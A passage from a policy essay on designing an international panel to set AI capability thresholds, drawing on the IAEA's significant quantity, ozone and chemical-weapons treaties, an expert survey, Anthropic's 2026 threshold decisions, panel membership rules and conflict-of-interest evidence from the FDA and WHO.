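The panel could in principle publish risk findings as well, but for now it would struggle. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on how to model AI risk, and that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model. The panel should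 therefore write its thresholds in terms of capabilities, and explain in words why it thinks each capability matters.

### The IAEA's eight kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors can't account for every gram, so they need a figure for how much missing material is serious. The agency calls this the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

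The figures came from an advisory group of safeguards experts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, says the group submitted them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and took care not to call them requirements. The IAEA also cited a 1967 UN document as a source.

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium*, called the figures "technically indefensible". They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and wanted roughly an eightfold cut, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. They pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium and that the United States had tested weapons with far less by 1951. Inspectors, they thought, should assume that any country could now do the same. They also argued that a safe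 figure should be well below what one bomb needs, because a country could take a little from each of several plants.

A simple example shows how much depends on the size of the significant quantity. Suppose a small plant makes plutonium fuel, and 15 kilograms of plutonium a year gets stuck in its equipment. The operators can measure the stuck material to within about 10 percent, so the amount they can't confirm grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, inspectors would become seriously worried after about five years. With a significant quantity of 1 kilogram, the plant would have to shut down and be cleaned out within the first year.

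The IAEA said the higher figures allow for material lost in manufacturing and apply to a country building its first bomb. It treated the nuclear powers' more material-efficient designs as special cases. According to Cochran and Paine, the agency also gave reasons unrelated to bombs, namely that it was short of money for inspections and that some plants could not meet even the existing accounting standards.

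The figures have not changed in the nearly fifty years since the "provisional" guidelines of 1977. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that they still appear in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore is more sympathetic to the IAEA than Cochran and Paine, but he describes a similar obstacle. Halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and because the agency is chronically underfunded, any change becomes a political fight among its members.

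Moore complains that people misread the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. He is right about the definition, but the misreading is unsurprising because the figure combines an estimate of what a bomb takes, a guess about who is building it, and a judgment about how much inspection governments will fund. Only governments can decide the last of these. The IAEA could publish its best technical estimate next to a separate, higher figure for planning inspections, and give the budget as the reason for the gap. Critics could then argue with the governments that set the budget.

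There is a case for leaving the figure alone, because inspection arrangements around the world depend on it and some governments might use any reopening of the question to raise it. But an AI panel will face the same temptation. If it can afford to test five models a year, it will be drawn towards thresholds that about five models a year cross. It should publish the technical threshold first, and then say which models it lacks the money to test.

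### Procedures that do get revised

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good example of a treaty that keeps up with its science. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. Article 2 lets them tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by an "adjustment". If every effort at consensus fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, without ratification by national parliaments.

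The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

It helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so some profited from a faster phase-out. Nobody in the nuclear industry would profit from a lower significant quantity, and an AI panel's thresholds will probably also have more opponents than supporters in business. The adjustment procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new group takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This is sensible because governments consent once to the subject, and the details can then change quickly.

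The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar short route for technical changes to its schedules, the lists that determine which chemicals face the tightest controls. Its members never changed the schedules in the first twenty years after the convention took effect in 1997. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. The schedules did not include the Novichok family. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October, and Russia objected and made its own proposal. In November 2019 the members adopted the Western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

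The procedure worked, but only after an attack, and it took more than a year from proposal to adoption. In the meantime, a general clause in the convention still banned any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule. An AI charter should likewise back its specific thresholds with a general duty not to release a model that the developer has good reason to think is too dangerous in some way the tests don't cover.

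AI thresholds will need much faster revision than either treaty. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent of it. By September 2026 they had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year. A review every four years would have missed the entire rise. Any threshold tied to a FrontierMath score would now put nearly every leading model on the same side of the line, so it would not help regulators decide which one to worry about.

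The charter can deal with this by having the threshold name the ability and an annex list the tests for it. The panel could replace a test that no longer works on its own authority, within weeks, but it would refer any change to the ability or to the acceptable level of risk to governments.

### What the experts surveyed wanted

The best evidence of how much experts agree on AI thresholds is an Oxford survey conducted with the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

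Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set one (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and favored panels that bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society (1.08). They also wanted thresholds updated frequently (1.47).

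They agreed much less about what a threshold should contain. The statement that divided them most was about whether to define some thresholds by training compute. They agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42), but not on which kind. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical or at least give a range. The average response on whether to automatically block a model that exceeds a risk threshold was 0.00, mainly because respondents did not trust current estimates of risk.

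As one might expect, respondents from companies gave a lower average score (0.5) than everyone else (1.33) to telling an independent public body that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

Schuett and colleagues call the survey's results suggestive and note that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea at all. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the answers are a poor guide to what governments in Africa or Asia would accept as legitimate. The responses are also two years old, and AI models have changed a great deal since. The survey provides good support for thresholds that outsiders can check, but very little help in choosing the numbers.

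### An AI threshold, field by field

Here is how a tired committee might write the threshold about the novice:

> A model is dangerous if it could provide significant assistance in developing biological weapons. Developers of such models shall take appropriate measures.

The clause is so vague that nobody would vote against it. A good biology textbook would meet its standard of "significant assistance," and a developer and a regulator could read the same test results and each sincerely believe that the clause supports them. A usable version has to fill in the eight fields in the table below. The numbers are illustrations, and the last column names the body that should choose them.

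| Field | Vague version | Precise version | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "biological weapons" | A known pathogen or toxin that could kill more than 1,000 people | Governments |
| Actor | Not stated | An adult with basic scientific training and no weapons experience | Governments, on the panel's advice |
| Capability | "significant assistance" | Completing a set of laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making the weapon, with harmless organisms | Panel |
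| Comparison baseline | Not stated | The same tasks with textbooks and a search engine, and no AI model | Panel |
| Test method and effort | Not stated | Two groups of 200 novices, assigned at random; safeguards off; a fixed amount of expert time spent getting the best from the model | Panel |
| Safety margin | "could" | Crossed, unless the 90 percent confidence interval for the extra success rate lies wholly below 10 percentage points | Governments choose the 10 and the 90; the panel does the calculation |
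| Consequence | "appropriate measures" | No release until independent testers have checked the safeguards | Governments |
| Review date | None | Six months after adoption, or sooner if a test stops telling models apart | Charter |

Each threshold protects against a particular threat from a particular actor. A model might save a trained virologist a year without helping a novice, or help a novice a lot without helping the virologist, so the panel needs a separate threshold for each.

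Developers will fight over the comparison baseline, even though it looks like a technicality. If the panel compares each new model with the models already on the market, each one may add too little to cross the threshold, yet after five releases novices could be getting a great deal of help. The panel can prevent this by comparing each model with what novices can do without any AI model. Developers will reply, fairly, that holding back their model makes little sense if a rival's downloadable model already gives the same help. Governments can weigh that argument when they decide on the consequence of crossing a threshold, but it shouldn't change the measurement.

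The rule on how hard testers must try is there because a lazy test understates what a model can do. If testers use a version that refuses dangerous questions, they learn about the refusals and nothing about the abilities someone could use after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse, the tools an attacker could buy, and enough time to find the prompts that work best. They should also keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train for them.

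A value judgement is easiest to miss in the safety margin, because there it looks like statistics. Suppose 20 of 200 novices complete the tasks without the model, and 36 of another 200 complete them with it. The model has raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 10. But with groups of this size, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 14. On the same data, the model passes if the panel must prove it dangerous and fails if the developer must prove it safe. Statisticians can calculate the interval, but they have no special authority to say who should carry the burden of proof.

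Putting the burden on the developer also has a drawback, because a completely useless model can fail by chance. If 10 percent of novices succeed without help, such a model would fail the test in the table about one time in twenty, or about one time in four with 100 people in each group. The IAEA's advisory group faced the same trade-off and included the chance of a false alarm among the four quantities it wanted to fix. The panel should publish the chance of a false alarm for every threshold, because developers will work it out anyway.

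A trial with 400 people is also slow and expensive, and developers release models every few months. The panel could begin with a cheap written test and clear any model that does badly on it. A model that does well would count as having crossed the threshold until a trial shows otherwise, and the developer could decide whether to pay for one.

Governments may take years to agree on the numbers in the last column, or never agree. The panel should therefore propose a default for each number, labelled as a judgement, that applies until governments replace it. It should also publish the effects of the alternatives, such as which existing models would cross a threshold set at 5 points and which would cross one set at 15. Ministers would then have a real choice, and they couldn't later claim that the science had determined the number.

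### Two thresholds that Anthropic applied to itself

Two decisions Anthropic made in November 2026 show how much these fields matter. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

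The wording let the company act before the evidence was complete, which a purely observational threshold would not have done. But an outsider can't verify an expectation in the way that the survey's respondents wanted. If Anthropic had expected nothing, no test could have shown that it was wrong. A panel's threshold about speed would also have to name its baseline period, since any speed-up is relative to some earlier period. The independent evaluator METR did this when it estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

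In the other decision, Anthropic went the opposite way, judging in November that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers existing weapons and the higher one covers novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, according to that model's September system card. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

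He has a point, and better tests alone would not solve the problem. Testers can write stand-in tasks for a known weapon and check whether people complete them correctly, but for a weapon that nobody has made, they have no known correct answers to check against. A finding that a model is below the higher threshold therefore depends heavily on expert judgement about what the test results imply. A panel that issues such a finding should say this in its text and set an earlier review date than it would for a finding supported by a trial.

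Anthropic wrote and applied both thresholds itself, so an international panel would have to decide how far to trust forecasts made by someone else. The panel should be able to declare a threshold crossed based on a forecast, if it publishes the forecast and a date by which events will have confirmed or refuted it, but it should never clear a model on a forecast alone.

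## Choosing the members

Forecasts, stand-in tasks and safety margins all depend on the judgement of the panel's members, so governments and developers will care a great deal about who they are. A charter has to specify who nominates the members, who appoints them, what they must know, how many can come from one country, how long they serve and who can remove them. Existing bodies handle nomination and appointment in four main ways.

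### Governments nominate and elect

States choose the scientists who review their claims to the outer continental shelf. Under the United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, the Commission has 21 members, who must be experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. Only states that have joined the Law of the Sea convention can nominate candidates, and a candidate needs two thirds of the votes cast. Each region gets at least three seats. Members serve in a personal capacity for five years and can run for re-election.

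Electing the Commission's members protects it from the complaint that strangers are ruling on a country's affairs. Members may still favour the country that sent them, and the treaty only partly guards against this. The seven members who examine a claim can't include nationals of the claiming state or anyone who advised it on the claim, but those people can take part when the full Commission considers the result.

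The Commission's most visible failure has been vacancies. States filled only 19 of its 21 seats at the first attempt in 2012, according to the United Nations' *Law of Sea States Parties Fill 19 of 21 Seats* (2012), and 20 in 2022. In 2024 UN officials were still trying to fill what they called a "long-standing vacancy" in one of Eastern Europe's seats. Cost probably explains much of this. The state that nominates a member has to pay that member's expenses, and from 2013 the Commission met for 21 weeks a year. The Commission once warned that states might not realise what a nomination would cost them.

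The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, has a review committee of 31 "government-designated experts". *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* gives African states eight seats, Asian and Pacific states eight, Western states seven, Latin American and Caribbean states five, and Central and Eastern European states three. The treaty's member countries agree which governments will fill the seats, each of those governments names one expert, and the member countries then confirm the appointments. Because there is only one nominee per seat, the member countries can check a CV but can't choose between candidates. The committee fills gaps in its knowledge by inviting up to 30 outside experts, and the treaty's budget covers travel for committee members from developing countries.

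Diplomats would accept government nomination more readily than any other way of choosing an AI panel. But it would also let the governments with the most at stake directly seat people who share their views on their countries' AI companies.

### A secretariat picks from an open call

IARC, the cancer agency that classified glyphosate, recruits a new working group for each meeting. Its staff choose the scientists, and governments don't vote on them. This keeps out political appointees, but the agency has to defend its choices alone. Critics of the glyphosate finding attacked individuals, including the group's chair and an outside adviser.

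The EU AI panel also began with an open call. The European Commission picks up to 60 experts, and at least four fifths must come from the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each of these countries, though the minimum applies only if a country has qualified applicants and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. If two candidates are equally qualified, it prefers the one from the underrepresented gender.

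The panel's membership closely follows the quotas. The European Commission lists 49 members from the EU and EEA, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU and EEA country except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three each. The other 11 members come from outside the EEA. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Most members are academics. The Commission looked for knowledge of specific subjects, such as testing the capabilities of general-purpose models, offensive hacking and measuring training compute.

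This route is good at finding specialists, but it gives the Commission a lot of power over them. The Commission appoints the chair, although the members recommend one. It also assigns members to tasks and decides who gets a second term. Its AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat and receives the panel's alerts. The experts are supposed to push that office to act, yet they depend on its parent body for their places. There's no sign that the Commission has abused this power, but the panel is only six months old, and experts who want to be reappointed may become more careful without being threatened.

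### A secretariat proposes and states approve

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus that August, sets the rules for choosing the UN AI panel. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposes 40 people, and governments vote in the General Assembly to appoint them for three years. He has to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balance the list by region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. At most two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody who works for the UN can serve.

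The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed them. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The list had 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States had two members.

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports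 that she also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes.

The complaint about transparency has some basis. The rules required the Secretary-General to publish the criteria for the call, but not a shortlist or his reasons for preferring one candidate to another. Publishing these would have taken little effort, though it probably wouldn't have won over the United States, which objected to the UN having such a panel at all. The vote was lopsided, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, was on the losing side. Another 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote, though that isn't strong evidence of their views, since states miss votes for many reasons.

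Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the delegate said Neznamov managed the bank. That overstates his job, since the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank responsible for "human-centric AI". He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, so the worry that he is close to the state was reasonable.

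Ukraine could only express its objection by abstaining on all 40 names. Mexico's delegate regretted that states had to vote on the list as a whole, but voting on each name would probably be worse, because rival governments would vote down each other's nominees and candidates who had criticised anyone powerful would be the easiest to defeat. A better rule would let any state object to a candidate in writing and publish its reasons. Reviewers from outside the secretariat would answer the objection in public, and the states would then vote on the whole list.

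With that change, and with published reasons for the shortlist, the UN's selection process looks like the best starting point for a threshold panel. States get a say in the membership, which gives the panel some legitimacy, but they choose from people whom specialists have already judged competent.

### Members choose their successors

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has recommended limits on radiation exposure since 1928, and regulators around the world rely on its advice. It is a charity registered in England and Wales, and its governing body, the Main Commission, is a "self-perpetuating board" (ICRP, 2025), so no government or company can vote a member in or out.

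Letting a panel choose its own members is the strongest protection against outside control, but it also makes a closed circle more likely, because experts tend to choose people they know. ICRP's *Guidelines for Selection of Task Group Members*, which cover its smaller working groups, acknowledge that a substantial majority of ICRP's members are men and tell selectors to consider younger and less well-known candidates. This guidance may help, but nobody outside the organisation can enforce it. When ICRP renewed its Main Commission in 2021, five ordinary members stayed on and two were new.

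Governments accept ICRP's self-selection partly because ICRP leaves national bodies to write their own rules. They would be much less willing to accept a self-selecting panel whose findings could stop a product from being sold. Self-selection also can't supply an AI panel's first members, and whoever chose them would influence the panel's views for a long time.

### Expertise and geography

Limiting how many members come from one country doesn't limit how many work there. The UN AI panel has two American members, but five others, from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, hold posts at universities in the United States, as does the Filipino co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa. Eight of the 40 members are therefore American or hold posts at universities there, without counting those who work abroad for American companies. A nationality limit can still bring in knowledge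 of different countries, since a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may understand Senegal's needs very well. It protects less against pressure from a government, which can put pressure on anyone who needs its visas or research grants. A charter could cap members by the country where they work as well as by nationality.

The two existing AI panels also differ in what their members know. The UN panel includes experts on children's rights, human-computer interaction and space radiation, which suits a body that reports on AI's opportunities and social effects. None of its members' short official biographies mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities. A threshold panel would need that skill most, and few people outside a handful of countries have had the chance to learn it.

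In this invented example, a threshold panel has 20 seats, and its charter requires five experts in each of four fields: AI model testing, hacking, biological weapons and trial design. It also requires at least three members from each of the UN's five regions and no more than two from any country. Reviewers apply the same standard to every applicant without considering nationality, and 88 pass. The table shows one way to fill the seats, and each cell gives the number chosen and the number qualified. The Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

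| Region | Model testing | Hacking | Biology | Trial design | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 2 of 12 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 13 | 0 of 10 | 6 |
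| Seats | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ignoring geography would not work. If seats went to regions in proportion to their qualified applicants, the Western group would get ten or eleven, and Africa, Eastern Europe and Latin America would get about two each. Letting each region pick its own members first would not work either. Africa and Latin America have the most depth in trial design, so they might send three trial designers each, which is already one too many, and no other region would feel responsible for finding model testers.

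The selection works if the selectors start with the scarcest field, which is model testing. Only 16 applicants can test models, and none is from Africa or Latin America. The selectors therefore take the only Eastern European tester, two from Asia-Pacific and two from the Western group. They fill hacking and biology next, and leave trial design until last because every region has people who can do it. The Western group ends up with six seats, which have to go to at least three countries.

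But the solution is fragile. If the Eastern European tester resigns, any replacement will break either the regional rule or the rule about fields, because no other Eastern European is qualified in model testing. The charter has to specify in advance which rule to relax. The continental shelf commission keeps a seat for Eastern Europe even if nobody fills it, which doesn't help the region. A threshold panel should instead give the seat to a qualified tester from anywhere and give Eastern Europe first claim on the next vacancy. It should also keep a reserve list of qualified applicants, as the EU does, so that it can replace a member within weeks without another round of nominations.

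### Terms and dismissal

Members of the EU AI panel serve renewable two-year terms. Members of the chemicals committee serve four-year terms, with at most two in a row, and members of the continental shelf commission serve five-year terms with no limit on re-election. Short terms keep a panel's knowledge current, which matters in AI because someone who stopped testing models two years ago may be badly out of date. But if short terms are renewable, members who want another term have to please whoever decides on the renewal.

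A single term of four years would remove that incentive. But the panel would lose people just as they became good at the job, so the terms should overlap. The chemicals committee arranged this by giving about half of its first members two-year terms. Members whose knowledge is out of date can call on outside experts, as that committee does.

The rules on removing a member are thin. The Commission can dismiss an EU expert who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality. The treaty's member states decide individual cases of conflict of interest on the chemicals committee. The resolution that created the UN AI panel has no dismissal rule, so it is unclear who could remove Neznamov if Ukraine's suspicions about him proved right.

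The charter should list the grounds for dismissing a member, such as a false declaration or a leak of confidential test results, and state that a member's votes and published opinions are never grounds. Without these limits, a government that dislikes a finding could dismiss the members who wrote it. Some power of dismissal is still needed, because otherwise a member who lied on an application would keep a vote. Someone other than the appointing body should decide each case, perhaps a small tribunal of people with no other role in the panel.

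### Experts who judge their own work

A well-chosen member can still be the wrong person for a particular decision. This happened in the WTO's hormone dispute. After losing in 1998, the European Community commissioned 17 new studies, passed a revised ban in 2003, and argued that the United States and Canada should end their sanctions. The WTO judges chose six scientists to advise them. Two of the six, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on the joint FAO/WHO committee whose findings the new ban rejected. Boisseau had chaired the committee's 1999 session on three of the hormones, and Boobis, who later co-chaired the pesticide meeting on glyphosate, had been one of the session's two rapporteurs.

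Europe objected to both men. The judges kept them, arguing that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own, that the committee's findings were a consensus and not anyone's personal view, and that the court needed people who knew the findings in detail. The two dominated the scientific advice. Of 62 written questions, Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while nobody else answered more than 31.

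In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that consulting Boisseau and Boobis had been improper and had violated Europe's right to a fair process. The judges who first heard the case had asked the two men to evaluate a European assessment that criticised their committee's work. The Appellate Body reasoned that someone in that position would naturally compare the two assessments and "favour or defend" the one he had helped to write. It found examples in the record. When Boisseau explained what evidence Europe would need, he started from the committee's own safe intake levels. When an American lawyer asked whether there was enough evidence to assess the other hormones, Boobis answered that his committee had thought so.

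The Appellate Body objected only to experts judging a challenge to an assessment they had written. It had no objection to experts with strong opinions, and it didn't say that experts could never explain their own assessment to a court. It also rejected a separate complaint about Boobis's funding from drug companies, because Europe had not shown that those companies were connected to the hormones.

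Excluding them made it harder to find suitable experts. The parties and international bodies had suggested 71 experts, of whom 35 were available and sent in their details. At least one party objected to 34 of the 35. Only six of the 35 had extensive experience in analysing risk, and all six faced objections. The Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but held that it could not outweigh the need for a fair process.

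A threshold panel can avoid most of that drawback by separating the two jobs. Suppose three of its five model testers write a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer challenges it with a new trial. The three should explain what they did and answer questions, then leave the decision to other members, including the two remaining testers. This is a good reason to have five testers rather than three. The rule should also cover the final decision, unlike the continental shelf commission's rule, which lets excluded members back in for the last stage.

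### People who sit on several panels

The same problem can arise when one person serves on several bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN AI panel and sits on the EU AI panel. He also led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety laboratory.

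Bengio is the only person on both panels, out of 99 members, and he would have one vote of 60 on an EU alert. But chairs and lead authors have more influence than a head count suggests, as the Appellate Body also noticed about Boisseau and Boobis. If the UN panel reported that a model was dangerous and the EU panel then sent an alert about the same model, the press would present this as two independent groups reaching the same conclusion. The more the two findings were written by the same people, the less the second would add to the first. And if a developer asked the EU panel to reject the UN panel's reasoning, Bengio would be in much the same position as Boisseau.

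There are still good reasons to allow the overlap. Few people outside the developers understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and banning anyone who has served on another panel would exclude many of the best. Someone on both the IARC panel and the pesticide meeting could have spotted early that the two were answering different questions about glyphosate. Having Bengio, whom the UN describes as the world's most cited computer scientist, also makes it easier to recruit other scientists.

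A more practical objection is time. A member who co-chairs one panel, sits on another and helps run a laboratory may struggle to read a 200-page test report in a week. This kind of work can also grow quickly, as it did for the continental shelf commission.

A threshold panel should therefore let its members serve on other bodies, but ask them to give the panel a minimum number of days a year. It should also bar them from deciding any challenge to an assessment they helped write, whichever body published it. When the panel cites another body's finding to support its own, it should name the people who worked on both.

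## Handling ties to industry

A member whose salary or laboratory depends on the company that built the model under review has a *conflict of interest*, a tie that could bias their judgement or that a reasonable outsider would think could. Barring members from judging their own work doesn't address such ties. They are common in AI because developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models and fund the research of many others. Banning every tie might leave the panel with nobody who can test a model, so it helps to know how much harm ties do.

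### What ties do to votes

The best measurements come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe enough to sell. The votes don't bind the agency, but it followed most of them between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. The FDA regularly granted waivers to members with industry ties when it judged that its need for their expertise outweighed the conflict, according to a 2006 review, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*.

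In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter matched the declared interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only tie was to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting its way, compared with members who had no ties. That would raise an even chance of voting for the drug to about 60 percent. Members who sat on an advisory board only for that company had almost five times the odds, which would raise an even chance to about 83 percent.

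By contrast, members with interests in both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. An expert who consults for six drug companies may not favour any of them.

The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. This hardly matters for deciding who should vote, because the votes lean the same way under either explanation, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. A waiting period after the last payment should reduce bias caused by money, but it won't remove the bias of experts who already favored the company when it hired them.

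Biased votes don't always change results. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing members with conflicts of interest would have made the margins less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have reversed any majority. This is less reassuring for a body as evenly split as Codex was over ractopamine than for a committee that usually votes 11 to 2, because a few biased votes can decide a close result.

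Panel members who represent the public can have ties to industry too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives, who may belong to advocacy groups that drug companies fund. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it screened its engineers but not its civil-society members.

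### Whether the panel needs industry's experts

Experts with industry ties are useful on a panel because they know things that outsiders don't. Someone who has run novice trials inside a company knows which prompts get the most out of a model, which tasks leaked into its training data, and which safeguards fail when users try to get around them. Academics rarely have the computing budget to learn this themselves. Without such people, a panel may write a threshold that no laboratory can measure, and developers will point that out. Excluding them also shrinks the pool of experts quickly, as the WTO's judges found in the hormone dispute.

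One argument against including industry employees is that if only the industry member understands how a test works, the rest of the panel can't tell when her account of it is biased, and she may not notice the bias herself. The FDA's advisers, by contrast, could read the same trial data as the company's consultants. A panel's finding could also stop a product from being sold, so even an honest vote by a company employee would look suspect to the losing side.

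Both arguments are strong, but they concern different stages of the work. The panel needs the knowledge while it gathers and interprets evidence, but the people who have it don't need to vote. Whether those stages can be separated depends on the kind of question the panel faces, and two international bodies illustrate the difference.

### Swine flu and the secret committee

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, spread from North America. On 11 June WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, followed the advice of its Emergency Committee of outside experts and declared a pandemic, the top of WHO's six-phase scale. The phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase six, so the declaration committed them to large purchases. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated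 fewer than six million people.

WHO kept the names of all the committee's members secret, except the chair's. It had a good reason, which was to shield the experts from lobbying while they deliberated. But the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether the experts whose advice had activated the contracts had ties to the companies that held them.

In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, a joint investigation by the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They found that three scientists who helped prepare WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had taken money for consulting or lecturing from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which made the main antiviral drugs. The scientists had openly declared these links elsewhere, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. Chan replied that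 commercial interests had never entered her decisions. In August, when the pandemic was over, WHO released the names of the Emergency Committee's members and the interests some of them had declared.

An outside review committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported to WHO's member states in May 2011. After interviewing staff and committee members and reading internal documents, it found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It thought critics had underrated a simpler motive, the desire of public health officials to prevent deaths. But it also found that WHO lacked a robust and open system for handling conflicts of interest. Keeping members' names secret might have suited a committee that met for a day, but this one served for more than a year, and the secrecy fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide.

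The review cleared WHO of its critics' allegation, roughly that drug companies had arranged a pandemic. It could not have detected a bias of the size Pham-Kanter measured. A member's slight lean towards declaring a pandemic would not show up in memos, and a committee that works by consensus leaves no individual votes to compare. So the review could refute the alleged plot, but it couldn't show that people without industry ties would have given the same advice. WHO could have made that question matter much less by publishing the members' names and declarations of interest in April 2009. It has since published the membership of its emergency committees.

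The critics also got a good deal wrong. A 2012 estimate led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the likely toll in the pandemic's first year between about 150,000 and 575,000 deaths, far more than the roughly 18,500 that laboratories had confirmed by August 2010, which many people took as proof of a false alarm.

### The ozone treaty's engineers

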